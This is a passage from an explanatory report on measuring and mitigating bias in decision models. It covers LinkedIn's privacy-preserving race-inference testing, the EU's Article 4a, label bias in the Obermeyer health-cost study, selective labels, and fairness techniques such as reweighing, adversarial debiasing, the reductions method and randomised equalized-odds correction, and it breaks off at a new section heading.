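3. The product team encrypts its results with a method that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers without decryption. The first team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's race probabilities and adds them up.
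4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group, and the system deletes the data on individuals.

The encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003 on artificial data with known answers. LinkedIn has used the system to test two products, one that ranks members and one that recommends items to them, and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. This is weak evidence that the groups fare equally. LinkedIn reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is significant. The intervals also don't account for errors in the race estimates. Members whose race is hard to estimate from their names and addresses count almost equally towards every group, which pulls any measured gap towards zero.

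The encryption protects members' privacy but does not make BISG more accurate. It is also expensive, because testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-team system. LinkedIn has to leave out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. It also could not simply extend the method to Europe, where countries lack comparable census tables and disagree on which ethnic categories matter. Migration status, religion and Roma descent, for example, matter more in some countries than in others.

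### The privacy objection

A firm that collects or estimates race creates new risks. Someone might identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or the firm might later use the data to discriminate. Osoba and colleagues accept that these harms fall hardest on the people the test is meant to protect, and that they grow as the firm holds more data and keeps it longer. BISG raises another problem because it assigns racial probabilities to people who may have chosen not to state their race.

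They reply that a firm that never measures disparities cannot find or correct them, and that it can measure them with much less exposure than critics fear. A test needs totals for each group, so the firm can delete the individual data as soon as it has calculated those totals. This reply works better for detecting bias than for correcting it. The corrections that Tenev tested on mortgage data, for instance, needed each past applicant's ethnicity for training.

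### The EU's Article 4a

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 4a allows firms to process special categories of data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The regulation calls finding and correcting bias a "substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination.

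The AI Act already gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and in deciding who gets access to essential services. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a high-risk screening tool can therefore now rely on the permission, as the vendor already could. The newly included firms can do so only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

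Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The firm limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the firm documents that access.
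- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed that it need only be necessary, but the Council and the European Parliament tightened the test, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had also asked for the stricter wording.

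*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by another law firm, DLA Piper, expects the article to give companies a clearer route to testing recruitment, credit and insurance models. But the article lets firms use sensitive data without obliging anyone to supply it, so a European employer may still face the low response rates that LinkedIn found. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could also stop a firm from giving the data to an outside auditor or a trusted third party. To be safe, a firm would have to run the test itself, even though applicants may be more willing to trust an outsider with their answers.

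## What if the records themselves are wrong?

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong for one group, a biased model can pass those tests.

Suppose a company has two groups of 1,000 employees, with 500 good performers in each. Managers record all 500 as good performers in group A but only 300 in group B. The other 200 all work at night, when managers are seldom there. The company trains a model on these records to choose people for promotion. The model's variables, which include working hours, let it reproduce the records exactly.

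| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good performers | 500 | 500 |
| Good performers in the records | 500 | 300 |
| People the model chooses | 500 | 300 |
| True positive rate, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| Share of good performers the model really finds | 100% | 60% |

Judged against the records, the model makes no mistakes and so satisfies equalized odds. A better model that chose all 500 good performers in each group would seem to make 200 mistakes in group B, for a false positive rate of 29% against 0% in group A. A company that used equalized odds to choose between the two models would keep the biased one.

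The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and their ratio of 0.6 fails the four-fifths rule. But we can't tell from this gap whether the records are wrong. At another company, group B might have only 300 good performers, all correctly recorded. The two companies would have identical records, models and results on every metric, although only the first is passing over 200 people who deserve promotion.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that adding label bias to several datasets made models much less fair than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group did. When that group's labels were even weakly biased, leaving the group out of the training data gave fairer results than including it. Collecting more records from a group, the usual remedy for a shortage, can therefore make a model less fair if the labels are biased.

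### A label that measures the wrong thing

A label can also be an accurate record of the wrong thing. In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that helped choose US patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. Its variables came from insurance claims and did not include race.

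The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 with their later costs and health. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the program. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Yet the model was roughly calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5%, costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

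The model could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An auditor with only the cost data would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

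They then trained three new models on the same kinds of variables, each to predict a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
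| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A separate simulation replaced healthier white patients above the original model's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it used patients' actual health that year, which would not be available to a model in advance.

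Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores. Changing the label reduced the bias much more. The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%.

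Later studies suggest that a better label helps but doesn't guarantee a fair model. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, built a model that predicts hospital and emergency visits instead of costs. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test on 114,311 patients, the model still underpredicted hospitalization for Black and Hispanic patients relative to white patients.

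Predicting cost more accurately can widen the gap. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts patients' costs much better than the score the US government uses to adjust payments to insurers. The share of Black patients placed in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs rose from 10.1% under the official score to 15.8% under the new model, and the share of Hispanic patients rose from 12.2% to 22.9%. If some of these patients cost little because they struggle to get care, payments based on the new model could leave too little money to treat them.

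A firm with several possible labels can compare them before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that needed only 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. For high-risk patients, the test flagged cost as a biased label and the number of chronic conditions as an acceptable one.

A firm that has only the wrong label can sometimes improve its model by removing variables. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same health data to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 variables and one that left out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients at every program size.

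Removing a variable helps if, among people who are otherwise alike, the variable raises the model's prediction of the recorded label while the true outcome goes down, or the reverse. In Suresh and Guttag's factory, closer supervision catches more mistakes. If two workers have the same number of recorded mistakes, the more closely supervised one has probably made fewer real mistakes but will probably have more recorded next year. A model trained on recorded mistakes would therefore be better at finding careless workers if it ignored the level of supervision. To confirm this, the factory would need to know how many mistakes workers really made.

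### Outcomes the firm never sees

With selective labels, the records lack outcomes for people the firm turned away. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can still compare approval rates, but has to estimate the missing outcomes to calculate true positive rates for all applicants.

Lenders use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, based on how approved applicants did repay. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical credit files. Loan officers approve 600 of them, and 90% of those (540) repay. The simplest form of reject inference assumes that 90% of the other 400 would have repaid too. This is correct only if the officers' reasons for choosing between these applicants had nothing to do with repayment. If the officers noticed warning signs that aren't in the files, the estimate is too high. Crook and Banasik tested this kind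 of assumption on consumer credit in 2004 and, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), found that it held only under narrow conditions.

Without such an assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 400 might have repaid, so the repayment rate for the whole group lies between 54% and 94%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats these missing outcomes as a compliance problem and develops ways to estimate a range of possible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy instead of a single answer.

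Differences between loan officers can narrow the range of possible repayment rates among rejected applicants. Suppose the lender assigns similar applicants to two officers at random. Of every 100 applicants, the strict officer approves 50, of whom 45 repay, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 60 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, 15 of the extra 30 borrowers repay. That 50% rate is far below the 90% that reject inference would predict from the strict officer's records.

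The lender can make the same comparison within each group. If the extra borrowers from group B repay much more often than those from group A, the strict officer may have held group B to a higher standard. The comparison is misleading if one officer gets easier cases or the two look for different qualities. It also leaves out the 20 applicants in every 100 whom both officers would refuse.

Random approvals can supply the missing outcomes. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year could approve 200 of them at random. If 100 repaid, it would estimate that 50% of all refused applicants would have repaid, give or take 7 percentage points. For a group with only 50 of the 200 loans, the margin would be about 14 points. The 100 defaults would cost the lender money and harm the borrowers. An employer could likewise hire a few rejected applicants at random, but that wouldn't stop a prejudiced manager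 from underrating them.

### How a model shapes its next training data

Once a firm uses a model, the model's decisions affect which outcomes enter the records. Suppose the company in the first example uses its model to choose people for a trial in a senior role. The following year, it has 1,000 new employees in each group, again with 500 good performers in each. The model selects 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. The company records those who do well in the trial as good performers and everyone else as not good performers, then trains a new model on these records.

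Even if managers now judge every trial fairly, the new records will show 500 good performers in group A and 300 in group B, so the new model will still find only 60% of group B's good performers. If the managers again overlook 40% of the good performers on trial in group B, the records will show only 180 of those 300, and the new model will find 36% of all the good performers in the group. In both cases, the true positive rate calculated from the records stays at 100% for both groups.

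The company can break this feedback loop by also giving trials to some people the model did not choose. If it randomly picked 70 of the 700 people in group B whom the model did not choose and judged them fairly, it would expect to find about 20 good performers, while a similar sample from group A would contain none. The second hiring model that Li and colleagues tested, which favoured applicants with uncertain prospects, also collects outcomes that a model trained only on past successes would miss.

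### When a correction can recover the right model

In some circumstances, a firm can train the right model on biased labels without correcting them. Blum and Stangl proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) for training with an equal opportunity constraint. The firm considers only models whose true positive rates, measured on the records, are equal across groups, and picks the one that disagrees with the records least often.

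Suppose the managers overlook 300 of group B's 500 good performers, this time at random, so that nothing in the data distinguishes the 300 from the other 200. Ordinary training produces a model that selects nobody from group B, because selecting all 500 would produce 300 apparent errors and selecting nobody produces only 200. Under the constraint, however, a model that selects none of group B's good performers must also select none of group A's, which adds 500 errors and brings the total to 700. Selecting all 500 good performers in each group produces only 300, so constrained training arrives at the right model.

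Equalized odds would rule out the right model here, because that model appears to have a false positive rate of 37.5% in group B and 0% in group A.

Blum and Stangl also allow for missing records and for imperfect predictions. Their result holds if both of these conditions are met:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best possible model, and ν is the share of group B's good performers with the wrong label. β₁ and β₀ are the shares of group B's good and poor performers whose records survive. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0, ν is 0.6 and no records are missing, so the left-hand sides of the two conditions are 0.4 and 1. Constrained training selects nobody if the first condition fails and everybody if the second fails. When group B makes up at most a quarter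 of the population and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold for any amount of bias, unless all the good performers are lost or mislabelled.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. It also extends the result to other patterns of error and kinds of model, provided the best model is fair and sufficiently robust.

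The guarantee also requires that group A's labels be correct, that the two groups have equal true base rates and be equally easy to predict, and that the managers' mistakes in group B be unrelated to the variables in the data. The last condition fails in the first example, where all the overlooked people work at night. The model that copies those records makes no apparent errors and already satisfies equal opportunity, so constrained training would still produce that model, which misses 200 good performers.

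A firm can give some records more weight instead of adding a constraint. If group B's records show 300 good performers and 700 others, counting each of the 300 as 7/3 of a person gives the same even split as in group A. Blum and Stangl show that this works for random labelling errors but can fail if records are also missing. Suppose a quarter of each group are good performers, and group B has 1,200 people, 300 of them good. Managers wrongly label 150 of the 300 as poor, and the firm loses the records of 600 people who really are poor performers. The remaining records show 150 good performers among 600 people, or 25%, the same as in group A. Because the recorded rates already match, reweighting changes nothing, and half of group B's good performers still have the wrong label.

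Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a different assumption. They suppose that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness metric, and that the people who recorded the labels stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. With demographic parity as the metric and a standard measure of closeness, this means that the bias changed the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group:

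true odds = recorded odds × e^λ

The method trains a model, measures the remaining gap between groups, adjusts the weights on the records and repeats. Jiang and Nachum proved that with the right weights, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a slightly different mix of people.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training then gave 88.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Their method reached 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved with the true labels. But they had set the method to predict "2" for 10% of images, which was the true rate. To do the same, a company would need to know how many good performers each group really has.

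Even knowing a group's true average might not be enough to correct the records. Suppose the records give half of group B a 45% chance of being a good performer and the other half a 15% chance, for an average of 30%, and the firm somehow knows that the true average is 50%. If managers overlooked 40% of good performers at random, as in Blum and Stangl's setting, the true chances are 75% and 25%. If the bias changed everyone's odds by the same factor, as Jiang and Nachum assume, they are 68% and 32%. The records fit both explanations equally well, but a firm that promotes everyone with at least a 70% chance would promote half the group under the first explanation and nobody under the second.

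### Checking against outside evidence

To find out which assumptions hold, a firm needs information from outside the records. When it is too expensive to measure the true outcome for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend considering a smaller sample. The company in the first example could ask independent assessors to review 100 randomly chosen employees from each group. They would find about 50 good performers in each group, whereas the records show about 50 in one and 30 in the other.

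The review would also show whom the managers had overlooked. If the roughly 20 missing people in group B were spread across shifts and jobs, random error would be a plausible explanation, and an equal opportunity constraint might help. If they all worked at night, the company would know that the constraint could not fix the problem and that it needed to assess night workers properly. The assessors would have to observe the work themselves, because a review based on the managers' notes would repeat their omissions.

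## How do the mitigation techniques work, and what does each guarantee?

A firm can reduce a disparity by changing the training data, the training itself or the finished model's outputs. Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. According to Chen and colleagues, the most widely adopted methods are reweighing, adversarial debiasing and equalized-odds correction, one from each stage. Each has some mathematical guarantee, but only for certain quantities on certain data. Any guarantee that uses labels assumes they are correct.

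### Reweighing

Reweighing changes how much each past record counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give a record from group a with label y this weight:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here P(a) is the group's share of the records, P(y) is the share with that label, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The numerator is what P(a, y) would be if the label were independent of the group.

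Suppose a company hired 300 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. Men are 60% of applicants and the company hired 40% of applicants, so if sex and hiring were unrelated, hired men would make up 24% of the records. They make up 30%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.24/0.30 = 0.8.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Men not hired | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
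| Women hired | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Women not hired | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted hiring rate is 240/600 for men and 160/400 for women, or 40% for both. If a training program does not accept weights, the company can get much the same effect by duplicating some records and dropping others. Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method that changes labels. In this example, it would relabel 60 rejected women as hired and 60 hired men as rejected, starting with the people closest to the borderline.

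Reweighing guarantees equal hiring rates across groups in the weighted training data, as long as every combination of group and label has at least one record. The trained model may still select groups at different rates. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on such data is "likely" to discriminate less.

To see why a disparity can survive, suppose the company hired 70% of applicants with relevant experience and 10% of those without it, regardless of sex, and a larger share of men than women had experience. The table shows the scores from a model that uses both sex and experience.

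| | Applicants | Hired | Score | Score after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with experience | 400 | 280 | 70% | 61% |
| Women with experience | 100 | 70 | 70% | 82% |
| Men without experience | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7% |
| Women without experience | 300 | 30 | 10% | 18% |

Reweighing changes every score, but with a cutoff of 50%, the model selects the same 400 men and 100 women with experience as before. The selection rates stay at 67% for men and 25% for women.

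Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that, in a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, which is the overall odds divided by the group's odds. In the example, the factor is 2/3 for men and 2 for women. The decision changes only for people whose scores were already near the cutoff. In simulations with many different scores, reweighing roughly halved the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

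Under the same formula, the smaller group's scores shift more because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate. This helps a small group with a low base rate but can harm one with a high base rate. In one of the simulations, a minority that made up 20% of the population had the predicted event more often than everyone else (13.5% against 10%). After reweighing, the model missed 37% of the minority's events, up from 31%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The labels in these simulations were correct. If the records had undercounted the minority's cases enough to make its base rate look low, reweighing would have raised its scores instead.

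### Fair representations

Another form of pre-processing replaces the variables. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method from 2013 that represents each person as a mixture of prototypes, or typical cases. An applicant might become 70% prototype 3 and 30% prototype 7. A program chooses the prototypes and mixtures to balance three aims: achieving demographic parity, keeping enough detail to reconstruct the original data, and predicting the label. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), Das, Uddin and colleagues summarize the intended result as data that still describes people well but obscures the protected attribute.

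If men and women have the same average mixture, any score that is a weighted sum of the mixture has the same average for both, but the shares of men and women above a cutoff can still differ. For example, every man might be half prototype 1 and half prototype 2, while half of the women are entirely prototype 1 and the rest entirely prototype 2. A cutoff can then select half of the women and none of the men, even though the averages match. The program also trades off the three aims, so even the averages may match only approximately.

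### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The predictor scores applicants, and the adversary predicts each applicant's group from the score. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train the predictor to produce scores that match the labels but reveal as little as possible about the applicant's group.

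Let g be the change in the predictor's weights that would increase its own errors fastest, and h the change that would increase the adversary's errors fastest. At each step, the program moves the predictor's weights in the opposite direction to:

g − proj_h(g) − αh

The first term reduces the predictor's errors. The second removes the part of the first term that lies along h, because that part could reduce the adversary's errors. The third increases the adversary's errors, and α controls how strongly. The program also retrains the adversary at each step so that it adapts to the changing scores.

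In the hiring example, an adversary with no information about an applicant does best by predicting a 60% chance that the person is a man. Its average penalty, on the logarithmic measure used to train the hiring model, is 0.67. Given the original model's decisions, it can predict 80% for selected applicants and 40% for rejected ones, which lowers the penalty to 0.59. Adversarial training aims to raise the penalty back to 0.67, the level at which the decisions reveal nothing about sex.

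The information given to the adversary determines which fairness metric it enforces. An adversary given only the score enforces demographic parity, while one also given the label enforces equalized odds, because the score can then improve its predictions only if it adds information about the group that the label lacks. For equal opportunity, the firm trains the adversary only on people with the favourable label.

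Zhang and colleagues proved that the predictor meets the chosen metric exactly if even the best possible adversary gains nothing from the score. They also proved that training reaches a point where the adversary gains nothing, provided that both models converge and the adversary's error is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They accept that most neural networks do not meet these conditions, and they call the training "touchy" because it fails quickly with poor settings. An adversary may also guess badly because it is too weak to find the information in the score. The firm therefore still has to measure the disparity on records it kept out of training.

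A guarantee of equalized odds does not determine which group's results will change. In census data, the original model failed to identify 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. After adversarial training for equalized odds, it missed 45% of the women and 43% of the men. The gap narrowed from 8 percentage points to 2, mainly because the model missed more men.

Zhang and colleagues also found, in an artificial example, that the predictor can use the protected attribute to cancel out a proxy. Ordinary training gave the proxy and the attribute a weight of 0.7 each, while adversarial training gave the proxy a weight of 0.6 and the attribute a weight of −0.6. A predictor that does not receive the attribute cannot make this correction directly and may have to rely less on the proxy instead.

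### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. The firm sets the largest difference it will allow between any group's selection rate and the overall rate, such as two percentage points. The program then trains a model and measures the differences. If the model selects men too often, the program adds a penalty for selecting a man and a reward for selecting a woman, then trains again. It repeats this until further changes bring little improvement.

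Suppose that each disagreement with the records carries a penalty of 1, and that selecting a man adds 0.2. Selecting a woman then subtracts 0.3, because the two adjustments have to balance across all applicants, of whom 60% are men and 40% are women (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3). For a man whom the company rejected, the penalty is 1.2 for selection and 0 for rejection, so his record gets a weight of 1.2. For a man whom the company hired, the penalty is 0.2 for selection and 1 for rejection, so his record gets the difference, 0.8, as its weight. The weights for women are 1.3 if the company hired them and 0.7 if it did not.

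These weights resemble those from reweighing, but reweighing calculates its weights once, from the records, while the reductions method keeps changing its weights in response to the model's decisions. If the surcharge rises above 1, the program treats hired men as examples of people to reject.

In the hiring example, a surcharge below 0.4 changes no decisions. Just above 0.4, the surcharge outweighs the benefit of selecting a man with a 70% chance of being hired, so the model stops selecting men. It still selects the 100 women with experience. Neither model selects men and women at equal rates, and the only fixed rules that do are to select everyone or no one.

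The method solves this by choosing at random between two models. For each applicant, the company uses the first model with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8. Women with experience are always selected, and men with experience have a 37.5% chance, so the selection rate is 25% for both sexes. The decisions disagree with the records for 300 applicants on average, compared with 200 before.

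If the company withholds sex from the model, the result is much worse. Experience is then the only variable left, and equal selection rates require the model to treat people with and without experience alike. Under this constraint, the model that best matches the records selects nobody, and it differs from the records in 400 cases. The reductions method needs group membership only during training, unless the model itself uses it. However, the most accurate fair model that doesn't use group membership may be of little use.

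Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound on how the final model will perform on new people. For most common kinds of model, and leaving out slowly growing terms, it has this form:

error ≤ lowest error possible within the limit + C/√n

gap for group a ≤ limit + C′/√nₐ

Here n is the number of records and nₐ is the number from group a. The constants C and C′ depend on how flexible the model is and how much certainty the firm wants. For equalized odds, nₐ counts only the people in the group with a given label, such as the 100 hired women. Quadrupling the number of records halves the extra terms. The constants are rarely known, so the bound is more useful for showing how quickly the gap shrinks than for estimating its size at a particular firm.

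The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model for the current weights, but training a complex model often produces only a good one. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proved that finding the best yes-or-no model under equalized odds is computationally intractable in general.

The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. It cannot enforce calibration or equal precision, because these depend on which people the model selects or gives each score. A firm that does not want randomized decisions can try a range of penalties and keep the best single model, but that model may be less accurate or exceed the limit on differences between groups.

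### Group cutoffs

Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and alters how the firm turns scores into decisions. The simplest method is to give each group its own cutoff. The firm adjusts the cutoffs until the groups have equal selection rates (demographic parity) or equal true positive rates (equal opportunity). Hardt and colleagues show that two fixed cutoffs are enough for equal opportunity if the scores vary smoothly.

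Equalizing rates across groups can leave every group worse off. In an experiment with Lending Club loans, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* set a separate cutoff for each income group to equalize the share of borrowers flagged as likely to default. The shares became nearly equal, but they rose from under 4% to about 40% in every group. Part of the rise came from the experiment also changing how it weighed false positives against false negatives.

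### Randomised correction for equalized odds

Equalized odds is harder to reach with cutoffs because moving a cutoff changes the true and false positive rates together. Two groups may have no useful pair of cutoffs at which both rates match. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random.

The lender in the loan example approved 80% of good borrowers in both groups, 20% of defaulters in group A and 5% of defaulters in group B. To match the groups, it can leave group A unchanged and adjust group B. Let p be the chance of a loan for someone in group B whom the model approved, and q the chance for someone it refused:

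0.80p + 0.20q = 0.80

0.05p + 0.95q = 0.20

The solution is p = 0.96 and q = 0.16. The lender turns down 4% of the group B applicants the model approved and approves 16% of those it refused, all chosen at random. The lender therefore makes 128 loans to people the model refused, and about 122 of those loans will default.

Hardt and colleagues find such probabilities with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints. These values are the best if the lender counts every mistake equally. But if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the corrected rule loses money, because its 260 defaults cost more than its 560 repaid loans bring in. The program's solution would then be to refuse everyone, which also satisfies equalized odds.

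With this correction, the lender's decisions can be no more accurate than its predictions for group A, the group it predicts worst. Because the correction uses randomness, two identical applicants can also get different decisions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that a widely used tool for choosing group cutoffs gave different outputs in otherwise identical runs until the researcher fixed its random seed.

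The correction guarantees equalized odds exactly if the lender knows how scores, groups and outcomes are distributed among the people it will assess. Hardt and colleagues also proved that correcting a sufficiently good score adds little expected loss. The ideal score is each person's true chance of the outcome, given all the variables and their group. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share scoring above a cutoff may differ between the lender's score and the ideal one. If d is the largest such difference for any group, outcome and cutoff, and a single mistake adds a loss of at most 1, the corrected rule's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d above that of the best possible rule satisfying equalized odds.

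Correcting a model after training can give much worse results if the model outputs only yes or no. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, half of all people have the favourable outcome. Group membership alone predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, and a test predicts it correctly 80% of the time, equally well in both groups. The most accurate yes-or-no model ignores the test and approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A correction for equalized odds that uses only those decisions and group membership cannot be right more than 50% of the time. A firm that built equalized odds into training could use the test alone and be right 80% of the time.

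Keeping the score would preserve the test results in this case. But Woodworth and colleagues show that even a score may not preserve them if the firm limits its model to very few variables. They therefore recommend using half of the data to train a model with an approximate constraint on bias, and the other half to correct the bias that remains.

Satisfying equalized odds also does not show whether the original score was biased. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, an insurer's best score combines a driving record with the applicant's group, and the correction removes the group from the score. In the other, a lender's best score is simply income, which differs between groups, and the correction adjusts each person's income according to their group. Many people would say the first correction removes profiling and the second is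 a form of compensation. A firm can tell which correction it is making only if it knows what its variables mean.

### What each technique requires

| | Access to training | New training runs | Group of past applicants | Group of new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | One | Yes | Only if the model uses it |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | One or more, with careful tuning | Yes | Only if the model uses it |
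| Reductions method | Yes | Many | Yes | Only if the model uses it |
| Group cutoffs and randomised correction | No | None | Yes | Yes |

Reweighing is the easiest of these to add to an existing training process. The reductions method gives a firm more control by letting it set how large a disparity to accept, but the method needs more computing. Adversarial debiasing requires a model that can be trained by gradient descent, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

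Das and colleagues note that post-processing suits firms that cannot access the training data or training process, as is common with a model bought from a vendor. But the firm has to know each new applicant's group when it decides, and using that information in the decision may be illegal. A US lender that cannot ask borrowers their race would have to estimate it from names and addresses, and errors in those estimates would carry over into the correction. To equalize error rates, the firm also needs recorded outcomes.

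Free software exists for all of these methods, but a firm may have to maintain it itself. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, of which 32% were still actively maintained.

### Where the guarantees weaken

With few records from a group, a firm cannot be sure that its correction worked. If one group has two people with the favourable label and another has three, the only true positive rates they can share in the data are 0% and 100%. Woodworth and colleagues point out that no finite sample can prove exact equalized odds. They calculate how many records are enough to distinguish no gap from a gap of at least α, with a chance of error of δ:

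n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² × P_min)

P_min is the share of records in the rarest combination of group and label. For a gap of ten points and a 5% chance of error, that combination needs about 10,300 records. Hired women are 10% of the records in the hiring example, so the company would need about 103,000 applicants. The formula is conservative because it must hold for every possible dataset. But even by the usual calculation, a true positive rate of 70% among 100 hired women has a margin of error of about nine points.

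Very small groups can also make a correction appear to fail. The COMPAS test data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one uncorrected model, the largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 100 percentage points. It fell to about 30 points when the researcher left out groups with fewer than 30 people. Group-specific cutoffs for demographic parity appeared to widen the gap in selection rates for two of the three COMPAS models, but without the smallest groups, they narrowed it for all three.

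A correction also covers only the groups the company lists. In the hiring example, the corrected rule selects 25% of men and 25% of women. If 10 of the 200 women under 30 have experience and 90 of the 200 older women do, the rule selects 5% of the younger women and 45% of the older ones. The company can add combinations of sex and age to the list, and the reductions method can handle many constraints at once. But the extra term in that method's bound depends on the number of records in each subgroup, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller subgroups.

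All these guarantees for new applicants assume that the applicants resemble the people in the records. This assumption can fail even if nothing in the world has changed, because some models, such as random forests, fit their training records almost perfectly, which makes their scores for those records misleadingly accurate. In data on mathematics students, group cutoffs chosen on a random forest's training records widened the gap in selection rates from 24 to 36 percentage points. Cutoffs chosen on records not used for training reduced the gap to less than one point.

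Changes in the applicants affect some metrics more than others. If half of the women applying to the company next year had experience and the men stayed the same, the corrected rule would select 50% of women and 25% of men. Equalized odds is less sensitive to such changes. If the share of group B who would repay a loan rose from 20% to 40%, the lender's correction would still work, provided that good borrowers and defaulters each got the same spread of scores as before. The correction would fail if the model became worse at recognising group B's good borrowers, for example because more of them had short credit histories. The lender would then have to calculate new values of p and q from the outcomes of newer loans.

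## How well does mitigation hold up in tests and in use?

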